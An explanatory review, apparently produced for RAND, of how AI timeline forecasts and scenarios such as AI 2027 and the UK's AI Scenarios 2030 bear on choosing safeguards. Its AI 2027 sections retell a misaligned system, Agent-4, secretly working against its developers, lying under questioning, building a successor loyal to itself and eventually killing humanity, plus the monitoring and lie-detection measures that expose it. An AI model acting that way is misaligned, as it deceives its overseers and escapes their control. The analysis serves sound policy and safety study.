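# How forecast scenarios for AI timelines and capabilities shape decisions about safeguards

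## Forecasts, scenarios and safeguards: the basic distinctions

Forecasts and scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) describe what AI systems may become able to do over the coming years, how soon, and with what consequences. Governments, research institutes, professional forecasters and AI developers publish them, and officials and company boards cite them when deciding which protective measures to adopt and when. Some of these measures take years to prepare, so decision-makers have to rely on forecasts or scenarios before they can see how AI develops, and they need to know which kind of account they are using.

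A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a range of dates attached: for instance (the figure is invented) that there is a 10% chance of an AI-run cyberattack shutting down a British hospital before 2029. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Change the stated level and the date can move by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a large survey of AI researchers whose central estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, the same survey gave 2116. (Language models did the primary drafting of this review, which comes from the American research organisation RAND; human researchers directed and checked it.)

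A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, with or without a claim that it is likely. Not everyone uses the word this way, and Spaniol's *Defining scenario* (2018) traces complaints about the confusion back to 1991. One current scenario is "Slow Burn", one of five futures in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In it, AI progress slows after 2028, firms use AI widely but allow it little autonomy, and the economy changes less than people expected.

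A safeguard is a technical, organisational or legal measure meant to prevent or limit harm from AI systems. Examples range from a setting that makes an AI agent ask a person before it deletes files to a law requiring developers to protect their models' weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) against theft. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government says it will require stronger safeguards. A developer might promise, without giving a date, that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, it will withhold that model until specified protections are in place.

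### Where scenario planning came from

Scenario planning began in the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, an analyst at RAND, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, a film-industry acquaintance, suggested calling them "scenarios", according to strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*. Kahn wanted military planners to see that different sequences of events led to very different outcomes. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland adapted the method at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, explains that Kahn's scenarios were paths from the present, while Wack's were alternative end states, regardless of the steps that led there. Neither Kahn nor Wack meant scenarios as forecasts or gave them probabilities. Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that forecasts were dangerous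 because they were so often right. They worked while the world stayed much the same and failed at the big shifts, when a company most needed them. He wanted to change how managers saw the world so that they would prepare for a shift they could not date. His team's main 1972 scenarios put an oil supply disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973.

### Predicting, testing and persuading

People use scenarios to predict, to test a plan and to persuade. The same text can serve all three purposes, depending on who uses it, but each purpose requires different evidence.

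Using a scenario as a prediction means treating it as what will probably happen, which requires a probability. Many scenario producers refuse to give one. The Hudson Institute, which Kahn later founded, takes this position in *The Use of Scenarios*, and the Government Office for Science likewise puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its work. The traditional reasons, which Millett collects, are that numbers look more precise than they are, that teams can agree on plausible stories but rarely on probabilities, and that managers who see a "most likely" scenario stop planning for the others. Millett himself, after more than a hundred scenario projects, favours assigning probabilities when an organisation has the time and inclination to work with numbers. In his experience, people never treat scenarios equally. They favour the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect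 the organisation's culture and wishful thinking, and stating a probability at least forces them to explain their reasoning. This seems true of readers too, who will usually supply a probability without noticing if they aren't given one.

Forecasts and scenarios often share a document, which makes them harder to tell apart. In their key findings, the British authors expect the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030. In "Open Frontier", one of their five scenarios, many companies and nations compete at the frontier. The finding is a forecast, though it has no number attached, and the scenario is a possibility to prepare for.

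To test a plan, by contrast, planners assume that a scenario is true and ask how the plan would fare. The scenario need not be likely, and the people who wrote it need not even believe it. By 1973 Shell's planners were convinced that an oil disruption was coming soon, yet Wack describes two "phantom" scenarios in which it came late. In one the delay was 5 years, roughly the time it took to bring a new oil facility into service, and in the other it was 15 years, roughly the time it took to pay the facility off. The team regarded both scenarios as illusions but used them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to AI, like that of defence planners who prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how probable it is. The British scenarios suit this use because they leave out any future intervention by the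 UK government, so departments can add a policy and see what changes.

Persuasion has been part of the method from early on. According to the Hudson Institute, one merit of scenarios is that they draw attention, sometimes dramatically, to possibilities that people would otherwise neglect. Wack's 1972 set included a family of scenarios designed to demolish the comfortable assumptions of Shell's executives. He judged the set a partial failure because no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on it. According to *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026), Shell's later scenarios had far deeper impact because senior leaders took more ownership of them, even though they were perhaps less farsighted. The fact that a scenario has influenced many readers is therefore no evidence that it is probable.

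### Why a detailed story is less probable than its parts

Take an invented story in which cyber defences hold up well. AI progress slows by 2028. Defenders get the best models before attackers do. Those models find the flaws in widely used software, vendors write the repairs, hospitals and banks install them, and attackers find no other way in. That makes six steps. Suppose each is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones have happened. A reader who nods at every step may come away feeling about 80% sure of the whole. The actual figure is

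0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. The steps need not be independent of one another, since the words "given that the earlier ones have happened" already allow for the links between them. Greater confidence helps less than one might think: at 90% a step the story still has only a 53% chance. And because no factor can exceed 1, an extra step can never raise the product.

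People tend to find a scenario more likely when it includes more detail, even though an added condition can never raise its probability. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer (a geometric mean) was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may also have brought to mind a route to the crisis that the first group had overlooked. In that case the first group's figure was too low, but the two figures still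 cannot both be right. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause is in place, and that this higher figure then pulls up their estimate for cause and effect together.

Planners can also use the same arithmetic to show that a reassuring scenario is unlikely. In one of Shell's 1972 scenarios, which the planners nicknamed "three miracles", oil supply continued to meet demand. The first miracle alone required large discoveries in all the relevant oil provinces at once. Wack reports that Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each province and very low for all of them together. If there were only three provinces and their chances were independent, the combined probability would be 0.3³, or just under 3%.

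A story's ending can be more likely than the story itself, though, because other events can lead to the same ending. Suppose that cyber defences hold up anyway in a quarter of the futures where the six-step story breaks down. That adds 0.74 × 0.25, or about 18%, and brings the total chance of good defences to roughly 45%. For the same reason, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in AI 2027, a detailed 2025 story about AI systems that take over AI research, does not refute it, even if the result is small.

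### The most likely year and the middle year

Published timelines often come down to a single year, which may be a mode or a median. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the probability reaches one half, so that arrival before it and arrival after it are about equally likely. Here is an invented forecast for the arrival of some AI capability:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
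|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 16% | 24% |
| 2029 | 10% | 34% |
| 2030 | 7% | 41% |
| 2031 | 6% | 47% |
| 2032 | 5% | 52% |
| 2033–2040 (3% a year) | 24% | 76% |
| After 2040, or never | 24% | 100% |

The mode is 2028 and the median is 2032. They differ because the distribution is lopsided, since the capability cannot arrive in the past but can arrive very late. Somebody who holds this forecast thinks 2028 is the most likely year, but also thinks there is a 76% chance that 2028 will end without the capability. A newspaper that prints "experts expect it in 2028" has therefore misreported the forecast, and a critic who says the forecast has failed if the capability hasn't arrived by the start of 2029 has misread it. The forecast has no average date, because it includes the possibility that the capability never arrives. Someone choosing a safeguard may need a figure other than the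 mode or the median. For example, a department that will accept at most a 10% chance of being late has to be ready by the end of 2027.

### Time horizons

Many recent timelines start from a measure that researchers at METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts; for some tasks it relies on estimates instead. It runs the AI system on each task six times. It then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human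 time. In symbols, with *t* for the human time and *h* for the 50% time horizon:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Take *h* as 8 hours and β as 1, both invented. The system then has a 50% chance on an 8-hour task, 80% on a 2-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is 2 hours. The same two numbers fix every point on the curve, which has an odd consequence. As a METR researcher concedes in a note on the method's limits, METR (2026), a model that gets better at very long tasks can flatten the curve and so *lower* its measured 80% horizon.

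A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the system usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed on another third. A system may also be too unreliable for tasks shorter than its horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

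The estimates are also rough. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's figure of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because a computer has to be able to score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks this makes people likely to read too much into even the 80% figures. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account from Newsroom America, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful.

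### A requirement postponed

Suppose a British official has drafted a rule requiring AI companies to protect their model weights to a fixed security standard. The rule is expensive and the companies dislike it. The official reads "Slow Burn", in which defensive capabilities "generally keep pace" with offensive ones, and postpones the rule, reasoning that better defences will soon make it cheaper or unnecessary. This is a deferral argument, a case for delaying a safeguard because of an assumed later development, here better defences.

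The Government Office for Science prepared the scenario with care, but it did so for testing policies and gave the scenario no probability, whereas the official is using it to predict. In "Open Frontier", another scenario in which AI progress slows, attackers generally outpace defenders. The scenarios also focus on outcomes by 2030, and defences that are adequate by then may not be adequate in 2028. In the official's favour, only one sentence of "Slow Burn" has to come true, and that sentence might also hold in many other futures. Whether postponing the rule is right depends on how likely defences are to improve, how soon they would do so, and how bad a mistake would be.

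## A single detailed story: AI 2027 and its models

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent attempt to tell one AI future in full. It describes, month by month, how an invented American company called OpenBrain hands its research over to AI systems. By December 2027, OpenBrain has reached superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

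Unlike the Government Office for Science, Kokotajlo and his co-authors were trying to predict what will happen, and they published the models behind their dates. An official who treats AI 2027 as a prediction is therefore using it as intended, but still has to judge how good the prediction is.

### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They started from the present and wrote what they thought would happen up to mid-2025, then did the same for each following period until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and began again many times. They report that they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and the first one they finished was a catastrophe. They then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point, which they found harder because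 this time they had an ending in mind.

*AI 2027* also drew on tabletop exercises, four-hour sessions in which 8 to 14 people act out the arrival of very advanced AI. The main page of its site lists about 25 exercises and over 100 reviewers. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists more than a dozen exercises and hundreds of reviewers, but further down it gives the number of exercises as over 30. The figures may date from different months or count different things.

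The exercises are poor evidence for the scenario's dates because each one starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The players therefore never test whether such a system arrives by then. The team chose this starting point because it was the last moment in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The AI followed human intentions in some sessions but not in others, and a few sessions escalated to a world war.

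AI 2027 expresses more confidence in its chapters on 2025 and 2026 than in the rest, because those chapters mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the 2027 chapters, AI speeds up AI research, and the authors thought that year's progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe. 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. They explained this in a footnote from the start, and in November 2025 they added a note to the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings".

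### The research behind the story

Five supplements accompany the scenario. The compute supplement estimates how fast the computing power for AI will grow, who will own it and how many AI systems it can run. It estimates that OpenBrain could run 200,000 copies of its coding AI at 30 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. The security supplement covers how well companies could protect their model weights and algorithmic secrets from theft. The AI goals supplement goes through the aims that an advanced system might pick up in training and finds no consensus on the question. The other two supply the scenario's dates. The timelines supplement forecasts when AI will take over coding, and the takeoff supplement forecasts how quickly superintelligence would follow.

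### From the time horizon to the superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each at that speed, on 5% of its computing power. Coding here includes running experiments but not choosing them.

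Their first method extends METR's trend in time horizons. It has five steps:

1. Take the starting point. In March 2025 the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was 15 minutes.
2. Set the target. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years on METR's kind of task, though his range ran from 1 month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central guess was 1.5 months.
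3. Choose a doubling time. They settled on 4.5 months as the median, between the 7 months that METR found for 2019 to 2025 and the much faster pace since 2024.
4. Choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings keep taking equally long, a 45% chance that each takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that they slow down.
5. Adjust the result. The forecasters add about 4 months to make the system fast and cheap enough, and take off about a month because companies have better models in-house than they release. They also shorten the wait to allow for AI already speeding up research.

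A rough calculation with Lifland's central values shows how much depends on the fourth step. If a working year has 2,000 hours, 10 years is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, which takes about 16.3 doublings. At a steady pace this gives

16.3 × 4.5 ≈ 73 months

and a date in spring 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the time needed for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

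which comes to about 37 months, or spring 2028. The choice of curve moves the date by three years before anyone makes an adjustment. Lifland and Jurkovic did not pick one curve. They ran a simulation that drew values from all these ranges, and for both of them the median came out at 2027.

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has compared AI systems with human experts. The forecasters first estimate when AI will roughly match the best humans on it, and they got 2026 by fitting a curve to past scores. They then list seven gaps that might remain between such a system and what a real job requires, such as working in a codebase of half a million lines or without tests to check its work. For each gap, they estimate how many months it would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Lifland's median estimates add up to 42.5 months, and those of FutureSearch,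 a forecasting firm that took part, to about 75. These totals are only a guide, because medians of skewed estimates don't strictly add. Finally, the forecasters shorten the total because they expect AI to speed up the research.

A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that forecasts of this kind have a bad record, because people keep finding new gaps after AI closes the old ones. The reply there is that the precedent deserves attention, but earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal. Lifland and Jurkovic did include a gap for unknown problems, which Lifland estimated at 5.5 months and FutureSearch at almost 15.

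After running the models, each forecaster gave an overall judgement that also allowed for outside events:

| Median year for the superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 | 2027 | no estimate |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Every overall judgement gives a later date than the models behind it, partly because the models assume no war, no supply crisis and no slowdown by governments or companies. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch's forecasters explain that they added about a year because governments may intervene and leading companies may stumble or may not put coding first. The ranges matter even more than the medians. Lifland, one of the story's main forecasters, gave an 80% interval for the arrival of a superhuman coder that ran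 from 2026 to beyond 2050, which a reader who saw only the story would not guess.

### From the coder to superintelligence

In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. A system that beats every human at all AI research tasks follows in August, one vastly better than the best researcher in November, and superintelligence in December. For each step, AI 2027 estimates how long it would take if only humans worked on the software, and then how much AI would speed up the work. If a step would take people five years (an invented figure) and AI makes the work 12 times faster, it takes five months.

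AI 2027 calls this speed-up the AI R&D progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 4 with the superhuman coder, 10 in June 2027 and about 50 in September. Hundreds of thousands of AI coders yield a multiplier of only 4 because somebody still has to choose the experiments, and the computing power to run them is limited. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold. Research that would have hit diminishing returns after ten years still reaches them, but sooner.

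When AI 2027 was written, nobody had observed a multiplier anywhere near 10, so its account of the second half of 2027 depends much more on judgement than the first method's extrapolation does.

### The dispute over the equations

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, published a long critique of the timelines model after going through its code. It mainly targeted the accelerating curve. In the formula above, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total can never exceed 45 months. On that curve the time horizon becomes infinite by December 2028, whatever its starting value. The method is meant to extrapolate METR's measurements, yet it gives nearly the same answer when those measurements are wrong by a factor of 900. If the best AI of March 2025 had managed only one-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, the superhuman coder would arrive 44 months later on the steady curve,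 but only about 5 months later on the accelerating one.

An infinite horizon would make sense for an AI that matched people on projects of any length. Lifland and Jurkovic also had reasons to expect acceleration. Doublings had become faster since 2024, and for people, at least, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two. These reasons support some acceleration, but they don't show that each doubling takes 10% less time. That figure and the first doubling time together determine the date.

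The authors also agreed that a graph they had posted on social media did not show a typical run of their model. In December 2025 they replaced a similar graph on the site, explaining that they had made a mistake in generating the original curve. They dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, which was based on in-house models being ahead of public ones. They accepted that their RE-Bench dates did not fit well with their own time-horizon trend, and that they should perhaps leave RE-Bench out. They defended guessing the highest possible RE-Bench score before fitting a curve, arguing that a fit with a guessed ceiling was better than no fit.

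The second method also had a bug, which the authors disclosed in December 2025. The code overstated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. In their example, the multiplier halfway there should have been 1.87 but came out as 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the model's median by about 9 months.

How much any of this damages the story depends on how the story relates to the models. titotal saw the timelines model as the first step in AI 2027's reasoning. The authors replied that they had built the models alongside the story and had not derived it from them. Their account of drafting and redrafting supports this, and so do overall medians that fall after 2027. Readers could easily have thought otherwise, though, because the site presents the model under the heading "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027". If the story came from the authors' judgement, as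 their reply suggests, and the models contain much of the same judgement, then the agreement between story and models on 2027 is weak confirmation. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged in a later disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

### Two endings

By September 2027 OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, an AI system that does research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals other than those its developers tried to give it. The company's safety researchers find signs that it is secretly working against them, a whistleblower leaks their memo, and the public is furious. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence is inconclusive, and the leading Chinese company is two months behind.

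In the race ending, they carry on, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 charms officials and runs a military build-up that China's AI matches. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, which secretly serves the interests of the old AIs. In 2030 the new AI kills almost all of humanity with biological weapons.

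In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and develops safer systems. It still reaches superintelligence before China, in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. The United States and China make peace, poverty and many diseases disappear, and people begin to settle the solar system.

### What has to go right in the slowdown ending

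AI 2027 assumes that a rapid series of safety methods works. The first exposes Agent-4. The company cuts the link through which Agent-4's half a million copies share their thoughts, and questions isolated copies about their past research. The copies contradict one another, and a newly trained lie detector catches them lying. It emerges that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to read the inner workings of AI systems, and that humans can at least partly understand its discoveries.

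The next system, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in plain English, so any serious plotting would show in its written reasoning. Reasoning this way slows research considerably, since Safer-1 multiplies its pace by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. By January 2028 the researchers have found a training method that instils the intended goals, which they use to produce Safer-2. Humans cannot follow the reasoning of Safer-3, so they rely on Safer-2 to check it. By the time of Safer-4, the first superintelligence, the AIs themselves have written most of the tests and safety arguments. The safety team knows that it has one chance to get this right, and some of its members beg for more time but are refused.

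AIs do most of the intellectual work in these months. AI 2027 estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do it without them. A footnote adds that the team even enlists Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, trusting that it can keep Agent-4 under control.

The institutions must also work. The joint committee must be able and willing to slow the company down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, quintupling its expertise in alignment, the work of giving AI systems the intended goals. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The rivals' chief executives cooperate in return for a place in the new leadership. Security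 becomes good enough to withstand attacks by foreign governments. Committee members can read one another's conversations with the AI, so nobody can use it to plot in secret.

The political assumptions are stranger. A leak and public anger have to come early enough to sway a committee that splits 6–4. Some of the people in charge dream of seizing power, but nobody tries. China considers war and decides against it. It has far less computing power, so it cannot keep the lead that OpenBrain gave up by slowing down. The treaty of July 2028 is mostly the work of American and Chinese AIs, and the Chinese AI betrays its own government. Even then, AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power or keeps it for good.

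*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, calls these developments "wildly optimistic miracles" and treats the race ending as the only realistic one. The AI Futures Project team partly agrees. In a closing note to the slowdown ending, the team describes its technical assumptions as optimistic and the ending as a whole as muddling through with a good deal of luck.

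The order of events matters for anyone thinking of postponing a safeguard. The better safety methods arrive after the committee decides to slow down, and largely because of that decision. OpenBrain gives up its best system, accepts a much slower one and puts far more people on the problem. Anyone who cites this ending as evidence that better methods are on the way must also assume the slowdown.

### Forecast or recommendation?

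AI 2027 presents both endings as forecasts and recommends neither. It says the story was not written in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it expresses hope that the story does not come true. The two endings are different kinds of forecast. The race ending follows the course that seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending starts from the same crisis but follows the course that seemed most likely to keep humans in control, so it is a forecast conditional on things turning out well. AI 2027 gives no probability for that condition. It does say that the committee's choice to slow down is better than its choice to race, but it rejects many of the other decisions in both branches.

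The AI 2027 group published its recommendation in July 2026 as a separate scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo: the United States and China strike a verified deal against runaway AI progress, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work on alignment. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the corresponding work takes about half a year, from October 2027 to April 2028. The group would therefore not want a government to plan on the faster scenario.

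### How the forecasts have moved

The forecast dates moved later within weeks of publication. In May 2025 Lifland revised both of his models after feedback, moving the median for the superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 in the first and from 2028 to 2030 in the second. In July the team noted on the site that its updates had moved the median 1.5 years later. On December 31, 2025, the team published a new model of both timelines and takeoff.

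The new model uses a slightly different milestone, the automated coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029 when the model came out. In April 2026 he moved it forward to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount, to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project said the forecasts changed because METR had revised its measurements and newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend seen since 2024. Both forecasters had assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, the figure he had started with a year earlier. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, which had been 3 years.

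Early in 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025. It judged that AI was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures, and that most of the other predictions were roughly on schedule. In one of the quantitative predictions, AI 2027 had coding agents scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems. The best systems that summer scored about 75%. Overall, this was a good result for such a specific story, although the team graded its own predictions and those for 2025 were the easiest to get right.

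By August the team had raised its estimate, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put real progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. If that ratio held throughout, the superhuman coder would arrive 26 to 33 months after publication instead of 23, between May 2027 and around the start of 2028. Superintelligence would follow between spring 2028 and early 2029. These dates are earlier than the April medians, even Kokotajlo's. But the calculation assumes that the hard steps still to come will fall behind schedule no more than the easy ones already taken, and the scenario's pace in 2027 depends heavily on AI speeding up its own development.

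The August update made that acceleration somewhat less abrupt. The model now allows for the time needed to train a new system before anyone can benefit from better algorithms, which lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff. The update also clarifies that the dates assume developers go as fast as technically feasible. A government that expects companies to pause, or intends to make them, would therefore have to add that delay to the dates.

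## Sets of contrasting futures: how governments and institutes build them

AI 2027 follows one chain of events to two endings, and a plan made for it could fail in a future that unfolds differently. Governments and research institutes often publish several contrasting scenarios instead, so that planners can test the same plan against each. These scenarios can't cover every possible future, so the selection affects which safeguards look necessary.

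The British government and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, both built their scenarios using morphological analysis. In this method, planners pick several uncertainties and list the possible outcomes of each. They then write down every combination of outcomes, discard the inconsistent ones and turn a few of the rest into stories.

### From 32 combinations to five British scenarios

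The simplest example is the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), prepared in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. More than 70 experts took part. Workshops and desk research produced 27 uncertainties, such as how well people can interpret AI models and how much people misuse them. The team grouped these into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both important for the future of AI and hard to predict: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.

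For each one, the team described two extreme outcomes for 2030. At one end of the safety axis, safety systems keep pace with AI development, and people put AI in charge of critical systems only where they have good reason to trust it. At the other end, safety work falls behind and AI gets into critical systems anyway because it is useful. The team admitted that two outcomes were an unrealistic simplification, but it kept the number of combinations down to

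2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

The team then tested whether each outcome could occur together with each outcome on the other axes. Five uncertainties form 10 pairs, and each pair can turn out in four ways, which makes 40 pairings to judge. To take an invented example, if the team ruled out low capability together with high use, eight of the 32 futures would disappear, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways. If it also ruled out open access together with high cooperation, only six more would disappear, because two of the eight futures with that pairing would already be gone. That would leave 18. As few as four exclusions of this kind can leave exactly 13 futures, the number on the Government Office for Science's shortlist.

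The published methodology does not list the pairings that failed, but it does record which outcomes the experts thought went well together, such as low global cooperation and less safe AI. Yet in "AI Disrupts the Workforce", one of the final five scenarios, safety scores 5 out of 5 and cooperation scores 1. The team evidently kept combinations that went against the experts' usual pairings and removed only those that seemed especially implausible.

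Experts voted on the 13 scenarios to help pick five that were diverse and interesting. The writers then restored the detail that the two-outcome axes had left out. They gave "AI 'Wild West'", for instance, a capability score of 3, halfway between the extremes.

### The 2026 update

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced the set, working with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The team kept the old uncertainties with small changes and added job losses as a sixth, because the old set had mixed up how widely people use AI with how AI affects employment. It also made limits on computing power and data part of the capability uncertainty, and renamed the safety uncertainty "security".

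Each uncertainty now has a scale from 1 to 5, whose ends mark the limits of what the team found plausible for 2030. A score of 1 for capability still means AI much more capable than that of 2026, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use. The team rewrote all five scenarios:

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
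|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | none | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The team says it used the same methodology as in 2023, but there is little sign that it repeated the combination step. Six uncertainties would give 64 combinations with two outcomes each, or 15,625 with five-point scales. The 2026 publication describes how the earlier team narrowed 32 combinations to 13 and then to five, but it reports no combination count, consistency test or vote for the new set. Instead, an annex compares each scenario with its predecessor and explains each score change. For example, the team lowered adoption in "Slow Burn" from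 2 to 1 so that the scenario would show the lowest level it considered plausible.

The team therefore seems to have revised the old scenarios rather than chosen afresh from a full list. Only "Augmented Growth" has entirely new themes. The team added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, and it replaced "Unpredictable Advanced AI", whose themes moved into "Take-Off". These edits are reasonable, and experts reviewed the results, but they mean that the new set rests more on judgement and less on systematic elimination than the phrase "same methodology" suggests. The editing also left an inconsistency, since the annex gives "Slow Burn" an access score of 2 and the scenario itself has 3.

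### What the British scenarios assume about safeguards

Both British sets are policy-free, meaning they leave out future interventions by the UK government. The 2023 team thought it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so it did not expect any of its scenarios to come true as written.

The rule also influenced which futures the team chose. Most of the experts believed that a good outcome would require government action, so in 2023 the Government Office for Science deliberately left out all largely benign scenarios. "Augmented Growth" comes closer to a benign scenario, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule. In it, allies including the "Five Eyes nations" have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so the British government seems to have intervened. Other governments are free to act in any of the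 scenarios. In "Take-Off", for example, the leading American companies merge into a partnership with their government, which decides who may use the best systems.

A policy-free scenario can still include plenty of protection. In "Slow Burn", defensive capabilities generally keep pace with offensive ones because AI helps people find and repair security flaws and write software with far fewer of them. Agents still surprise their operators by deleting emails, and fake video and audio badly damage trust in elections. Investors have cut back after a market correction in 2028, which has held back research on making AI itself safe.

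Low adoption also limits the damage in "Slow Burn". Legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition discourage firms from giving AI much access or autonomy. An official who assumes that the defences in "Slow Burn" will exist but expects firms to adopt AI quickly has combined parts of two scenarios, and nobody has checked that those parts are consistent.

"Open Frontier" is a useful comparison because AI there is about equally capable, progress slows at the same time and safety research is cut similarly. Yet its security score is 2 instead of 4. Many more organisations have access to near-frontier AI, often as open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can easily remove. Businesses also give AI more autonomy. Attackers run cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and operators sometimes lose control of AI systems altogether.

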